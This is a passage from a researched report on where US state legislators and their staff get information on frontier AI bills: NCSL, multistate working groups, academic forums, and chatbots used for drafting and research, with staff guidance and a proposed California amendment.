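NCSL, the source of the staff counts, also serves as a research office for every state legislature. It offers legislators and their staff research, training and support (NCSL, *2025 Annual Report*, 2025). Its staff also brief committees. *AI Regulation and AI Government Use* (Canada, 2025) is one such briefing, given to a Vermont House committee in May 2025. An aide can learn from NCSL how other states define a frontier model, which helps the aide spot borrowed text. It is harder for a general research service to judge whether the definition makes technical sense.

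Companies help pay for some of NCSL's work on AI. The agenda for a September 2023 meeting, NCSL's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2023), lists 24 sponsors, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The legislators met at the AT&T Forum in Washington. Microsoft, Google and the software industry's trade group BSA each had their own session, and Microsoft's covered what policymakers should consider when writing legislation. No consumer or civil rights group was on the programme. The NCSL Foundation paid for a meeting in February 2025, where the speakers included an OpenAI engineer and an Adobe lobbyist (NCSL, 2025). Legislators chaired both meetings, and companies know their own products, but legislators who wanted to learn how to question a company's draft would have heard a good deal of their information from companies.

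The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group was the largest network of state legislators working on AI. Maroney told Pluribus News about his plans for it in May 2023 (*Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*), and by October 2024 it had more than 200 members from at least 45 states. Legislative staff could also join. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a Washington think tank, ran the meetings, some open to outside experts and others only to lawmakers and their staff. A bipartisan committee of lawmakers and one state official chose the topics. Its members included Kristen Gonzalez, whose New York committee later amended the RAISE Act. The group had a dispute over the forum's role as convenor.

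In early 2025 opponents of state AI regulation accused the Future of Privacy Forum of using the network to spread restrictive bills. An opinion article on Fox News claimed that the think tank was drafting state bills and had received nearly $5 million from federal agencies under Biden. Senator Ted Cruz also criticised the forum, according to *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that was itself one of the critics. The bills at issue concerned discrimination by automated systems, not frontier models. Consumer groups disliked them too, but because they thought companies could avoid the duties by having a person approve the system's output without really checking it.

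In Tech Policy Press' *2025 May Be the Year of AI Legislation*, the Future of Privacy Forum had already denied drafting bills and said lawmakers had asked it to be a neutral facilitator. It told critics that its federal grants paid for other work and that more than 90 percent of its funding came from the private sector. That answers the charge of government influence but leaves it open to a charge of industry influence. The critics produced no draft that the think tank had written. Still, the network could spread bill text regardless of who ran it. In an open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, its members promised to share resources and mentioned model legislation by individual members, which other members did not necessarily endorse.

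The Future of Privacy Forum withdrew on February 25, 2025, to protect its reputation for neutrality. The lawmakers continued without it, and in May they were preparing a letter opposing the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025).

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy started another forum that September. *The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) describes invitation-only sessions for legislators and their staff, with a steering committee of legislators and a council of academic advisers. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* called the forum a chance for a fresh start. University researchers have less at stake in a bill than a developer or an outside sponsor, so they are useful contacts for the aides who meet them there. Participants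 can't reveal who said what, which encourages frank questions but prevents the public from seeing who influenced a legislator.

Future Caucus, a nonprofit for young elected officials, set up a smaller group of six Democrats and six Republicans. Future Caucus' *Twelve Young Lawmakers Join Forces to Shape State AI Policy* (2025) lists Alex Bores and Doug Fiefia as members, so the sponsors of the New York and Utah frontier bills were in the same group months before Fiefia introduced his. Both had worked in technology and could explain technical clauses to the other members. According to Future Caucus' *National Task Force on State AI Policy* (2025), the group planned private briefings and two policy memos and was due to finish in November 2026.

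### AI tools for research and drafting

A chatbot is the only one of these sources that can read a draft at any hour. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) reports that NCSL's surveys found 44 percent of legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024. According to NCSL's slides on the 2024 survey, staff from at least eight states were using AI tools and staff from at least 20 were considering them. Will Clark of NCSL thinks actual use is higher, because some people won't admit to it. Most of the 40 Ohio legislators who answered a March 2026 poll also used AI in their legislative work, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

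AI tools appeal most to legislatures with few staff. South Dakota's has about 60, the fewest in the country. Representative Kent Roe runs first drafts of bills there through Grok, xAI's chatbot, to refine them, find similar laws in other states and look for constitutional problems. In Vermont, Representative Monique Priestley uses AI to check lobbyists' statements during hearings and says she has caught some of them lying. Iowa's House has a specialised tool, Legible, which staff of both parties used in 2025 to analyse and track more than 2,000 bills.

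Chatbots can speed up several parts of an aide's work on a frontier AI bill. An aide could ask for a clause-by-clause comparison of a new draft with SB 53, a summary of a long redline, or examples of hypothetical companies that a definition would cover by mistake. The aide can check most of this by reading the clauses or doing the arithmetic. A chatbot might well have flagged that SB 1047 treated an exact copy of a model as exempt, but someone would still have had to ask it and then persuade the bill's author to fix the problem.

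Using AI for legal research is riskier. Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas representative, finds that AI models make things up most often about case law. Roe sometimes runs a prompt "ten times or a hundred times over" to find the right answer, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The head of South Dakota's legislative research office points out that drafting lawyers remain a safeguard. But if AI lets members request many more bills, those lawyers will have less time for each one.

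AI tools can also bring in outside influence. An aide who asks ChatGPT about a frontier AI bill is consulting a product of a company that the bill would regulate. No legislature has reported a slanted answer, but a subtle slant would be hard to detect. A chatbot asked for a definition may also repeat the wording of an existing law, including its compromises.

Idaho's Legislative Services Office gave its staff written guidance in April 2026. McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome* describes a guide to the principles and a worked example. The guide explains that chatbots predict text rather than look up facts, so staff can use them to draft, summarise and format but should not rely on them to verify data. A prompt should give the chatbot a role, a task, a format and a source. If staff cannot remove confidential information from a prompt, they must not use AI for the task.

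In the worked example, staff use ChatGPT to summarise a treatment center's state funding for a budget committee. The example ends with the instruction "This is where we leave ChatGPT and do the remaining work by hand", and staff then check every figure and statement. For an AI bill, the confidentiality rule may matter more than the checking. An aide can delete a company's name from a private redline, but if the wording itself is confidential, the aide would have to read it without a chatbot's help.

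Few offices have rules like Idaho's. The share with a formal AI policy rose only from 20 percent to 23.5 percent, while the share of staff using AI more than doubled. Washington's legislature is redrafting its policy, partly to settle whether the prompts staff type into a chatbot are public records. If they are, outsiders could sometimes see what an aide had asked about a lobbyist's text.

In California, Assemblymember Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026, to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. Two thirds of each house and then the voters would have to approve it. Krell told NPR (*A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write*, 2026) that legislators could still use AI to research, summarize and compare laws. The amendment would invalidate any law if AI had replaced human judgment in making it.

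Two law professors told NPR they worry about legislators relying heavily on AI. Ryan Calo fears that legislators may never learn to write laws, and Cary Coglianese fears that they may stop thinking problems through. But Coglianese also thinks AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice, and legal experts pointed out that legislators already adopt lobbyists' text with few or no changes. Under Krell's amendment, a law could be struck down if its author had accepted a chatbot's text without thinking about it, but not if the text came from a lobbyist.

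Krell did not explain how anyone would decide whether AI had replaced human judgment. A court would probably need the drafts and the author's correspondence, which California's Legislature can keep from the public.
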